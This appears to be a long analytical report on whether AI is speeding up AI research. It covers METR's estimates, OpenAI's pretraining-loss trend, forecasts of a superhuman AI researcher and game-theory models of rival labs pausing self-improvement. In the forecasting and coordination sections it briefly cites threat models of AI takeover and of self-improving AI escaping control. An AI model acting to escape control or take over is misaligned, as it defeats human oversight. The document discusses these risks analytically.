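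This would also explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. METR's reference period, March 2024 to October 2025, contains OpenAI's first year of faster progress, so the field's later pace is compared with one that had already increased. nostalgebraist adds that Anthropic's models had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI's before either break. After both breaks, Anthropic was again faster, and it took the lead. That change of leader would make the field's record rise more steeply even if AI had contributed nothing to either company's research.

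Epoch AI's April analysis supports the idea that reinforcement learning alone can double the pace. It compared four measures of ability and found that progress on ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index sped up when reasoning models arrived. A one-off jump plus a trend two to three times as steep as before described the change best. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It suggests that companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of task. But it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in the trend.

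The timing fits nostalgebraist's explanation poorly, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before its trend changed. The explanation works only if Anthropic needed most of another year to apply reinforcement learning on a large enough scale. METR was in a good position to check this because it saw Anthropic's reinforcement learning data, but what it published doesn't settle the point. The factor that Anthropic redacted from its researcher's answer could be this increase in reinforcement learning.

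METR accepts that factors other than AI were probably more important in late 2025, but thinks AI is now the main reason the faster pace has lasted. nostalgebraist's comparison with OpenAI suggests that no new reason is necessary, because OpenAI stayed on its steeper trend for a long time when agents could do little research. If METR is right, Anthropic's pace should rise further as its models improve, and OpenAI's trend should steepen a second time now that its researchers use agents heavily. Both trends should continue in straight lines if nostalgebraist is right.

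### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that most of modern AI's intelligence comes from pretraining and that later techniques mainly harness it. He therefore considers progress at predicting text the key to understanding progress in AI. He published OpenAI's figures even though they show competitors more clearly where the company stands. He hopes developers will agree on common limits based partly on such figures.

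*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how a model's loss is calculated. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability for each possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, averaged over the passage, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. If a model gave the correct tokens probabilities of 80%, 50% and 30%, the three values would be 0.22, 0.69 and 1.20, and the loss would be about 0.71.

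OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on the same set of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend put the speedup at between four and ten times.

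Mowshowitz (2026) notes in a November article, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although almost three years separate them. OpenAI's models became far more useful in that time, almost entirely through post-training and reasoning. The break came with GPT-5.3, when loss began to fall steadily. An unreleased model that Cotra and Denain left out of their fit has a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra.

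Some of the pattern could come from the measurement. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it may not have corrected for this. If the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, which would make the later models look worse and hide some of the progress before 2026. But a change in 2024 couldn't produce a sudden fall two years later. OpenAI also says that the test set is small, and Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is but does not rule it out.

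### Why scaling laws predict a slowdown

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from the compute used to train it. A common form is

loss = E + A / C^α

C is compute, and A and α are constants. E is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Suppose the rest of the loss is 0.50 and every tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of what is left. Three such increases lower it to 0.40, 0.32 and 0.256, which are reductions of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.064. A company that increased its compute tenfold every year would see its loss fall by less each year.

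Better algorithms have the same effect as extra compute, so they can keep the loss falling steadily if they improve quickly enough. But to match the size of OpenAI's break, the loss would have to fall seven times as fast. If the formula's constants stay the same, that would require effective compute to grow more than ten-million-fold in the time it used to take to grow tenfold.

Nobody estimates that AI has sped up research by nearly this much. Cotra's tenfold uplift is for labour, and corresponds to a two- or threefold gain in algorithms. A new kind of model could change the constants in the formula, and changes to the training data could lower the loss on this test. If neither happened, the rate before 2026 was probably far below what OpenAI's research and chips could have achieved.

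### The case for a backlog

In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) offers an explanation of this kind that relies on ordinary human research. OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. That date is close to Cotra and Denain's break. If OpenAI spent two years collecting improvements that it could not yet use in a large model, they would all appear in the model's loss at once.

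A second backlog would then extend the fall. During those two years, OpenAI's supply of chips grew faster than its pretraining runs, so once it had solved its pretraining problems, it could make up for the missed increases in size over a few months. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. The largest training runs take three or four months by outside estimates, so there was time for several overlapping increases in scale.

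GPT-4.5 supports this account. OpenAI released this unusually large model in February 2025, and Mowshowitz notes that its loss was similar to that of the much later GPT-5.5. OpenAI could therefore already reach that loss with a bigger model, but it then went back to models with a higher loss. Part of the fall in 2026 only returned the company to a level it had reached a year earlier.

gw doesn't claim to have proved any of this, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat, and criticises Cotra and Denain for leaving it out. It doesn't exclude a contribution from AI. OpenAI's researchers gave Codex some credit for GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining, and agents may have helped to clear the backlog sooner. But the two backlogs can account for both the date of the break and its size, while a gradual increase in the use of agents accounts for neither very well. OpenAI's median researcher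 still used agents only modestly at the start of 2026, and the work behind a model released that February would have begun months before.

### Anthropic's loss and the missing break in capability

If a backlog explains OpenAI's break, Anthropic should show a smaller break or none, because it had no two-year gap in pretraining. Based on the loss curve from Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, METR says the company's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, according to the Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). METR thinks part of the difference arises because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling.

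Most of OpenAI's sevenfold change therefore seems specific to OpenAI's history. The smaller change at Anthropic is harder to dismiss. A moderate speed-up in research would produce roughly this change, though a larger model such as Mythos would also lower the loss.

The two companies' curves can be compared only by their shape, because they come from different test sets and the companies split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. For example, if a model's total loss on a word is 1.4, its loss per token is 1.4 when the word is one token but 0.7 when it is two, even though the model is no better at predicting the word. Several OpenAI employees replied that it isn't hard to adjust for this.

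More strangely, OpenAI's loss does not match what models can do. Neither ECI nor METR's capability index, which METR introduced in its November tests of public models, shows a break in early 2026. METR would have expected one, because the ability to predict text is probably related to at least some aspects of intelligence.

In a note on December 5, three METR researchers suggested an explanation. A model's benchmark result depends partly on how well it predicts each token and partly on how well it uses additional tokens. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, trying an approach, finding a mistake and starting again. Models can write at length on the tests behind both indices, while the loss measures only how well they predict the next token in text they didn't write. The balance between these two abilities has varied over time among OpenAI's models.

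Suppose, with invented numbers, that from 2024 to 2025 better prediction added 2 points a year to a capability index and better use of tokens added 12. If OpenAI then turned back to pretraining, prediction might add 8 points in 2026 and use of tokens 6. The contribution from prediction would have quadrupled, but the total would still be 14 points a year. The fall in loss would reflect a change in where progress comes from rather than faster progress overall.

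Kaplan describes the reverse case, in which large-scale reinforcement learning raised ECI scores a great deal but hardly changed the loss. Loss therefore misses much of what makes models capable. METR's explanation is consistent with this, but it remains a hypothesis, published in a type of note that METR reviews less thoroughly than its research reports. Alternatively, a real acceleration may not show up in the indices. dprkay suggests that capability indices may tend to form straight lines because benchmark writers respond to what models can do and developers train their models to do well on benchmarks.

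The absence of a break in early 2026 fits nostalgebraist's view of Anthropic better than it fits an industry-wide, AI-driven acceleration, but the evidence is weak. OpenAI's agents did most of their work later in the year, and METR's index covers only public models, while some of Anthropic's most important points come from models that aren't public.

### Data that would separate the explanations

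OpenAI could test the backlog explanation by publishing how much compute went into each model. Raschka asks for the same chart with training compute in place of dates. If the recent models lie on the same curve as the old ones, OpenAI trained larger models. If their loss is lower than the old curve predicts for the same compute, the algorithms or the data improved, and the distance from the curve would measure the improvement. To show whether AI was responsible, OpenAI would also have to say when its researchers had the main ideas and how long they waited to use each one in a training run.

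Measuring the loss on other kinds of text would also help. OpenAI's test set is its own code, and a company can lower its loss on code by adding more code to the training data. If agents wrote part of the test set, newer models might also have a lower loss on it because they were trained on more code in the same style. A similar break in the loss on ordinary prose would make both explanations less likely. That loss should be measured per character to remove the effect of differences in tokenization.

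The most useful figures from Anthropic would be its monthly research staff and research compute since 2024. A sharp rise in research compute from late 2025 would support Tadepalli's explanation, and a sharp rise in staff would support the employees who credited hiring. If neither grew faster than before, the case that AI sped up progress would be much stronger. Anthropic could also disclose how much reinforcement learning went into each model. If that amount rose steeply in late 2025 and has since levelled off while progress continued at the new rate, the result would be hard to interpret, because reinforcement learning might have a lasting effect on the pace. If AECI rose faster than OpenAI's scores ever did for the same amount of reinforcement learning, catching up could not fully explain the rise.

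Capability scores for unreleased models at OpenAI and Google DeepMind would show whether the other leading companies have sped up too. All of them have capable agents, so a speed-up caused by AI should appear at each company, with timing that matches how heavily its researchers use agents.

OpenAI's next few models will provide some of the evidence, even without further disclosure about the past. If a backlog of delayed projects and missed increases in size caused OpenAI's break in trend, the loss should fall more slowly over those models as the backlog runs out, even though agents will be doing more of the research.

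## Forecasts of when AI research will be automated

The current rate of model improvement isn't enough to predict when AI research will be automated, because the pace may change again. The AI Futures Project published a forecast on November 10, 2026. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

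They define a superhuman AI researcher as AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and keep the AI than employ the best human team in the world without AI. The AI must do all the coding for a leading AI project. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), it also needs a top team's judgement about which directions to pursue, how to design experiments and what the results mean. The definition compares AI alone with people alone, so a company could reach this milestone while its human researchers were still useful.

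### How METR's estimate became a 1.7-fold speed-up

METR estimated that Anthropic's models now improve 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI causes about 80% of the extra speed. The extra speed is 0.9 times the old pace, so AI alone would bring the pace to

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

This matches the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use. Dividing the credit in logarithms instead gives 1.9^0.8, or 1.67, so the choice of method matters much less than the inputs. METR wouldn't be surprised by a total pace from 1.3 to 3 times the old one, which would put AI's part between 1.24 and 2.6. If AI caused only half of the increase to a 1.9-fold pace, its part would be 1.45. 凤凰网 reports that the AI Futures Project itself considers the 1.9 well supported by a public chart, but the 80% and 1.7 much less well supported.

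The group then worked out when its own scenario, *AI 2027*, reached the same speed. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. Algorithms are only part of overall progress, and a new one improves an AI model only after the company has used it in training. The group therefore reproduced the scenario's rough trend in its current forecasting model, which reached an overall speed-up of 1.7 in about April 2027. By this measure, Anthropic is five months ahead of the scenario.

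### Six ways to get a date

Lifland and colleagues used several methods, and the dates they produced differ by more than a year.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full simulation, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
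| Davidson's simple model | sometime in 2027 |
| Growth in Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
| Growth in the labour uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

The earliest date comes from the group's full simulation, the AI Futures Model. Each run uses different values for uncertain quantities. The forecasters kept the runs in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026, and half of those reached the milestone by February 2027. In the typical run they kept, AI already had the research judgement of a median human researcher in September 2026. That is doubtful, because the public models that METR tested couldn't design a useful new test of AI, and OpenAI's staff complained about their agents' judgement. When the forecasters instead kept only runs with a speed-up of about 1.2-fold in May 2026, they got a later date, because the speed-up in those runs was growing more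 slowly.

A simpler version starts from a lower level of judgement and extends its recent growth in a straight line. The two dates depend on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the inputs.

The index method starts from how much each extra point of capability multiplies researchers' output. That multiplier seems to have grown. If it keeps growing at the same rate, the milestone arrives in December 2027 assuming staff's own reports of uplift are accurate, or in July assuming AI contributed almost nothing until a year ago. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if software improvements alone are enough to make self-improvement accelerate, an assumption Davidson thinks could turn out true or false.

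The automation levels come from Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI leads or helps with. In August, none of the research was yet at the top level, where AI works fully autonomously, so that level has no trend to extrapolate. The last method assumes that labour uplift grows exponentially. Lifland and colleagues think it may grow faster than that, but also that staff may exaggerate the uplift. This method and the extrapolations of judgement and automation levels all leave out any further speed-up from automation. If this feedback loop is as strong as the group believes, all three give dates that are too late.

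### What the August forecast missed

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who made the same group's most aggressive forecast, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. He also gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

The August forecast focused on an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, meaning AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Lifland and colleagues based their simplest version on how many times faster AI makes those engineers. They subtracted 1 from that number, so that no help counts as zero, and assumed that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's central guesses were that AI made engineers twice as fast, that the remainder doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would require a 20-fold speed-up. The remainder would then have to grow from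 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

Small changes to these guesses move the date a long way, as the same calculation shows.

| Speed-up of coding in August 2026 | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | February 2029 | May 2028 |
| 2 times | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4 times | September 2027 | May 2027 |

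Anthropic's staff surveys support the values in the bottom right corner. Staff reported a median or average speed-up of 4x. The growth in these reports implies a doubling time of about 3.5 months, after correcting for Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually far above the trend. Kokotajlo chose more cautious values, partly because METR's trial had measured much smaller gains and partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

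The three forecasters combined this method with two others, based on time horizons and company revenue. Their median dates for the Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Three months later, all three expected AI to reach the harder milestone of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

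In November, Lifland and colleagues considered whether they had chosen the wrong values or built the wrong model, and reached no firm conclusion. One of the main explanations they suspected involves coding by AI that is close to being an Automated Coder but isn't one yet. An older assumption may also have contributed. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December 2025, forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. If METR is right, that assumption was a serious mistake.

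*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already brought Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder back from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new data on time horizons. Kokotajlo had also required an Automated Coder to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80% success, but he cut this to one year because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. No measurement determines whether one year or three is the right threshold.

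### Other forecasters and other milestones

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and reports strong progress, but it hasn't given a probability of success. The system would work under human supervision, so it might not meet the AI Futures Project's milestone if it still relied on people for judgement.

Jack Clark of Anthropic forecasts a more demanding milestone, AI that builds a better version of itself without human help. He told Axios that this was "more likely than not" by the end of 2028, and had published a probability above 60% that AI would fully train its successor by then.

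Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, which is now only months away. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described this broader milestone in an essay. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of powerful AI by then at about 6%.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also reports forecasts of two other events. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. Christiano's dates can't be compared directly with the others, because a takeover depends on how companies use and control their systems as well as on what the systems can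 do.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI alone beats the best human research team | probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | AI alone beats the best human research team | under 50% in 2027 |
| OpenAI | AI researcher works under human supervision | target of March 2028 |
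| Clark | AI builds its successor autonomously | over 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Patel | superintelligence | by 2030 |

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the forecasts are about different milestones, shown in the middle column. Someone could accept Clark's 60%, OpenAI's target and Patel's date without contradiction. Lifland and colleagues disagree with Mowshowitz about the same milestone, but only about whether its probability is above or below 50%. The forecasts also rest on different assumptions about policy. The AI Futures Project's forecasts apply only if nobody deliberately slows down, so a pause that delayed automation to 2029 wouldn't prove them wrong.

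Earlier in 2026, Todd similarly estimated that an intelligence explosion would probably come in three or four years if the trend held steady, and could come in one or two if the trend accelerated. The choice between a forecast of 2027 and one of 2030 therefore depends largely on whether the acceleration at Anthropic is real and will last.

### Reasons to expect later dates

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, initially endorsed METR's findings but later had doubts. One doubt is about the step from automated AI research to AI that beats experts at everything. AI may need data from other fields that more research inside an AI company can't supply, so a superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 while superintelligence is still years away. METR's report has no evidence about this step, so it shouldn't change the mind of anyone who expects progress to stall there.

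Tadepalli also doubts that AI has made researchers as productive as they report. In an informal poll in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them 12 times as fast. Tadepalli's calculation assumes a more modest 7 times. At that speed-up, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, to losing the AI. In OpenAI's survey, the median answers to a similar question were only 40% of headcount or 30% of compute. Under the same assumptions, these answers imply that AI makes researchers only about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by 10–12%.

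This speed-up of 1.3 is lower than the 1.7-fold increase in labour that the headcount answer alone suggests, because Tadepalli treats a faster researcher as more valuable than an extra one. It's probably also too low as a measure of everything AI adds, because OpenAI's question compared its best agents with GPT-5.2, an older model that people were already using, rather than with no AI. Tadepalli accepts that the true figure is higher, but thinks it is still far below 7. Comparing 1.3 with 7 also assumes that AI helps about as much at OpenAI as at Anthropic.

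Extra compute for experiments could account for part of the gap. Tadepalli calculates that doubling the usual growth rate of this compute would make progress 1.24 times as fast without any additional help from AI. Dividing METR's 1.9 by 1.24 leaves a speed-up of about 1.5 times from everything else, which is still large but less than the AI Futures Project attributes to AI alone.

Google DeepMind's new Gemini models have caught up with the public models of OpenAI and Anthropic. If strong internal models gave a company a decisive research advantage, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli concedes that DeepMind may still be behind on internal models. It could also have made up for less help from AI with more chips or better ideas. Its recovery is therefore a reason to doubt that help from AI already determines which company leads, but it is weak evidence about when that will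 happen.

Naam objects to the way forecasters measure progress. By his figures, at an 80% success rate, the original *AI 2027* scenario has AI completing tasks 111 times as long as those OpenAI's agents manage on real work, and 114 times as long as those agents manage inside Google. The scenario was much closer on METR's cleaner tasks, where the 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central version of the scenario at the end of 2025. Impossible or vague requests inflate Naam's ratios, but anyone who extrapolates from clean tasks still has to assume that AI will manage messy research soon afterwards.

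### How past forecasts have done

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including some made for a forecasting panel called LEAP. The general public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

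| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

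Todd's forecasts for both tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Todd often forecast results halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, but the fast trend continued.

AI researchers' forecasts about mathematics were even less accurate. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. This makes researchers' distant dates for other milestones much weaker evidence that those milestones are far off, although much of AI research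 lacks the definite right answers found in mathematics.

Company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd finds that a good rule was to allow six to eighteen months for whatever they expected in six. OpenAI announced its March 2028 target for an automated researcher 29 months in advance. If the same one-to-three-times range applied, the researcher would arrive between March 2028 and early 2033. However, Todd's rule comes from shorter predictions, and OpenAI says it met its earlier goal of an AI research intern on time.

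AI test scores have risen much faster than forecasters expected, but forecasters were right to expect little effect on economic output and employment by now. AI research may be easier to automate than other work, because AI companies employ the people who build the tools and can adopt them immediately. Still, underestimating progress on tests doesn't necessarily mean forecasters have also underestimated how soon AI will replace researchers.

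The AI Futures Project also graded its own scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75% in July, and the group's August estimate was 70–90%. OpenAI was earning about $20 billion a year in revenue, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Progress on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, was much slower than predicted. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

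In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence in 2027. If progress had continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, this period would have fallen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected slower growth in compute and staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

AI's contribution to research was one of the measures that lagged most. The newsletter Second Thoughts points out that it was at 17% of the predicted level by the group's own estimate, and that the overall 65% came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. Nine months later, the group considers the same contribution five months ahead of schedule. AI's help has certainly grown since, but part of the February shortfall arose because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. AI's contribution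 is so hard to measure that a new estimate can make a scenario that looked far too fast look too slow, without a matching change inside the companies.

### Why agreement among forecasters can mislead

In November, many people moved their forecasts to earlier dates, but Mowshowitz notes that they were responding to the same METR report. Suppose five forecasters each give a 20% chance of automated AI research in 2027, and all five publish a new estimate of 50% because the report justifies that increase. A reader who counts two of those changes as independent evidence would arrive at 80%, and one who counts three would arrive at 94%, although the evidence supports only 50%. If METR overestimated AI's share of the acceleration, all five forecasts are wrong for the same reason.

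The AI Futures Project's methods overlap in a similar way. Its simulation uses METR's estimate directly, while the methods based on staff surveys and automation levels use other data from Anthropic. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Todd extended the same automation figures and also found that research could be nearly fully automated by the end of 2027. This confirms the arithmetic but adds no new data. An error peculiar to Anthropic, such as staff overrating its models, could affect several of the dates at once.

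OpenAI's target and Clark's probability both came before METR's report, so they are more independent of it. They draw on valuable inside knowledge of the two companies, but such predictions also influence investors and potential recruits. Mowshowitz already took the companies' statements seriously, so his views changed little after the report, while people who had dismissed the statements changed theirs a great deal. An inspection of OpenAI or Google DeepMind as thorough as METR's inspection of Anthropic would add more information than several new forecasts based on the Anthropic data.

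## Theory and simulations of whether rival companies would coordinate

The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down. A company that believed them would have to decide, perhaps within a year, whether to keep automating its research or pause, without being sure what its rivals would do. Game theory is the mathematics of decisions like this, where each side's result depends on what the other does. It can show what the companies would have to believe, and be able to check, for a deal to hold, but not how likely a deal is.

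### A two-company example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two equally advanced companies each choose whether to pause self-improvement or continue. If there is no disaster, a company that continues alone gains 10 and the other gains nothing, while each gains 5 if both make the same choice. Each company loses 20 in a disaster. The probability of disaster is 10% if both pause, 30% if one continues and 40% if both continue. A company that continues alone can therefore expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. The table shows what a company can expect in each case.

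| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 2.5 | −6 |
| Company continues | 1 | −5 |

Each company prefers to pause if the other pauses, but to continue if the other continues. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each company's choice depends on how much it trusts the other to pause. With these numbers, a company should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to pause too.

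Now suppose continuing is somewhat less dangerous, with a 20% chance of disaster if one company continues and a 30% chance if both do.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 2.5 | −4 |
| Company continues | 4 | −2.5 |

This is now a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by continuing whatever its rival does, so both continue and can expect to lose 2.5 each, although each would have gained 2.5 if both had paused. Trust doesn't solve this, because a company that is certain its rival will pause still does better by continuing.

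Verification could remove the incentive to cheat. If a company saw its rival break the pause and immediately did the same, the rival would end up with −2.5 instead of 4. Even a one-in-four chance of this would reduce the expected gain from cheating to about 2.4, slightly less than the 2.5 from keeping the agreement.

In both versions, the heads of both companies could sincerely say that they want a joint pause, so their goodwill is little guide to what they will do. Their beliefs about the danger and their ability to check on each other matter more. One company's belief can be enough to prevent a pause. If a company accepts the higher probabilities of disaster but knows that its rival believes the lower ones, it will expect the rival to continue, and will continue as well.

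### Whether two projects are more dangerous than one

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, analyses a similar game with only one variable. Self-improvement brings a benefit of 1 to the company that starts it and causes expected damage r to both companies. If two projects do twice as much damage as one, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when r is between 0.5 and 1. When r is lower, both companies gain by going ahead, and when it is higher, starting would be a mistake even for a company with no rivals.

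But two projects might be no more dangerous than one, because self-improving AI might either always escape control or never escape it, and nobody yet knows which. Under this assumption, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. If r is above 1, it is a stag hunt, in which companies continue only because they expect each other to.

Conitzer compares rival AI companies to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone. But if one lights them, the other might as well too, since that won't change whether the house burns down. Conitzer thinks people would get into this situation mainly through habit, because they had always lit small candles safely and now only big ones are on sale. AI companies may likewise expect one another to press on because they always have. If that is the whole problem, a credible joint announcement could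 solve it without penalties for cheating.

Companies would first have to agree roughly on how large r is. In October 2026 Conitzer took part in a working group that tried to list the conditions under which starting RSI would make sense. The members were all sceptical of going ahead, yet their conditions ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to making sure AI would not send probes into space. Conitzer attributes this range to the members having different scenarios in mind. Companies with money at stake will probably disagree at least as much, so some may believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma while others believe they are in a stag hunt.

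### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which a team can move faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, and the probability that this AI is safe equals the team's safety level. When µ is large, skill matters more for winning than cutting corners does. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

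The table applies their formulas to a few cases.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity reduces the risk, and more teams usually increase it. Surprisingly, information increases it too. When everyone can see everyone's capability, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. If e is 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, and one that is 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1. Teams that know nothing about capabilities, including their own, take the most care. The third row shows an exception, where open information can be safer than private information because enmity and the importance of skill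 are both low.

This seems to be an argument against publishing measurements such as OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss, which show competitors how close they are. But the teams in this model choose their safety level once and can't make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. The companies care only about profit. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the companies' top speed, and disaster becomes possible once the leading company gets ahead of that research. If racing carries little risk, both companies race. If it carries a lot, the leader does better by slowing to the pace of safety research, even if it is the only one to slow down for a while. At intermediate risk, racing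 and keeping pace with safety research are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do, as in the stag hunt.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because a company gives up less growth by keeping to a safe speed. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, safety research moves at half the companies' top speed. Pacing becomes possible once the risk from racing, expressed as a constant rate, reaches 0.5 per unit of time, and all-out racing stops being stable above 1. If safety research moved at 90% of top speed, these thresholds would fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

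In this model, information about rivals usually helps. A company that can see a rival speed up can respond, and the prospect of that response discourages the rival from trying. If companies delay releasing their best models, one that breaks the agreement can gain a bigger lead before anyone reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing then survives only if the delay is short enough. The two models are compatible because they describe different situations. Information about who is ahead encourages risk-taking in a race without an agreement, but once companies have an agreement, they need that information to enforce it.

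### Why a company might refuse

A lead is probably worth most when self-improvement begins, because the leader's AI can then help extend the lead. In the first version of the two-company example, raising the sole leader's gain from 10 to a little over 12 is enough to turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. The best counterargument is that the danger also grows, and both companies share it. If the leader's gain doubled to 20, pausing together would again be the better choice if the harm from a disaster rose from 20 to about 48. At that level of harm, a company would do better to pause even if its rival didn't.

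A disaster can't cost a company more than everything it has. Fudenberg and Koh assume that it would cost companies only their future profits, and note that pacing would be easier to support if companies also counted the harm to everyone else. The companies' leaders and staff may well count that harm, since they would suffer in a disaster too.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes some people's view that their own side should win the race and use its lead to make AI safe. It argues that racing makes this harder, because faster development leaves less time to study each generation of AI, and competition draws people and AI systems away from safety research to capabilities work. The argument is weaker for a company with a very large lead, which could stop and use that lead to work on safety, but no company seems to have such a lead now.

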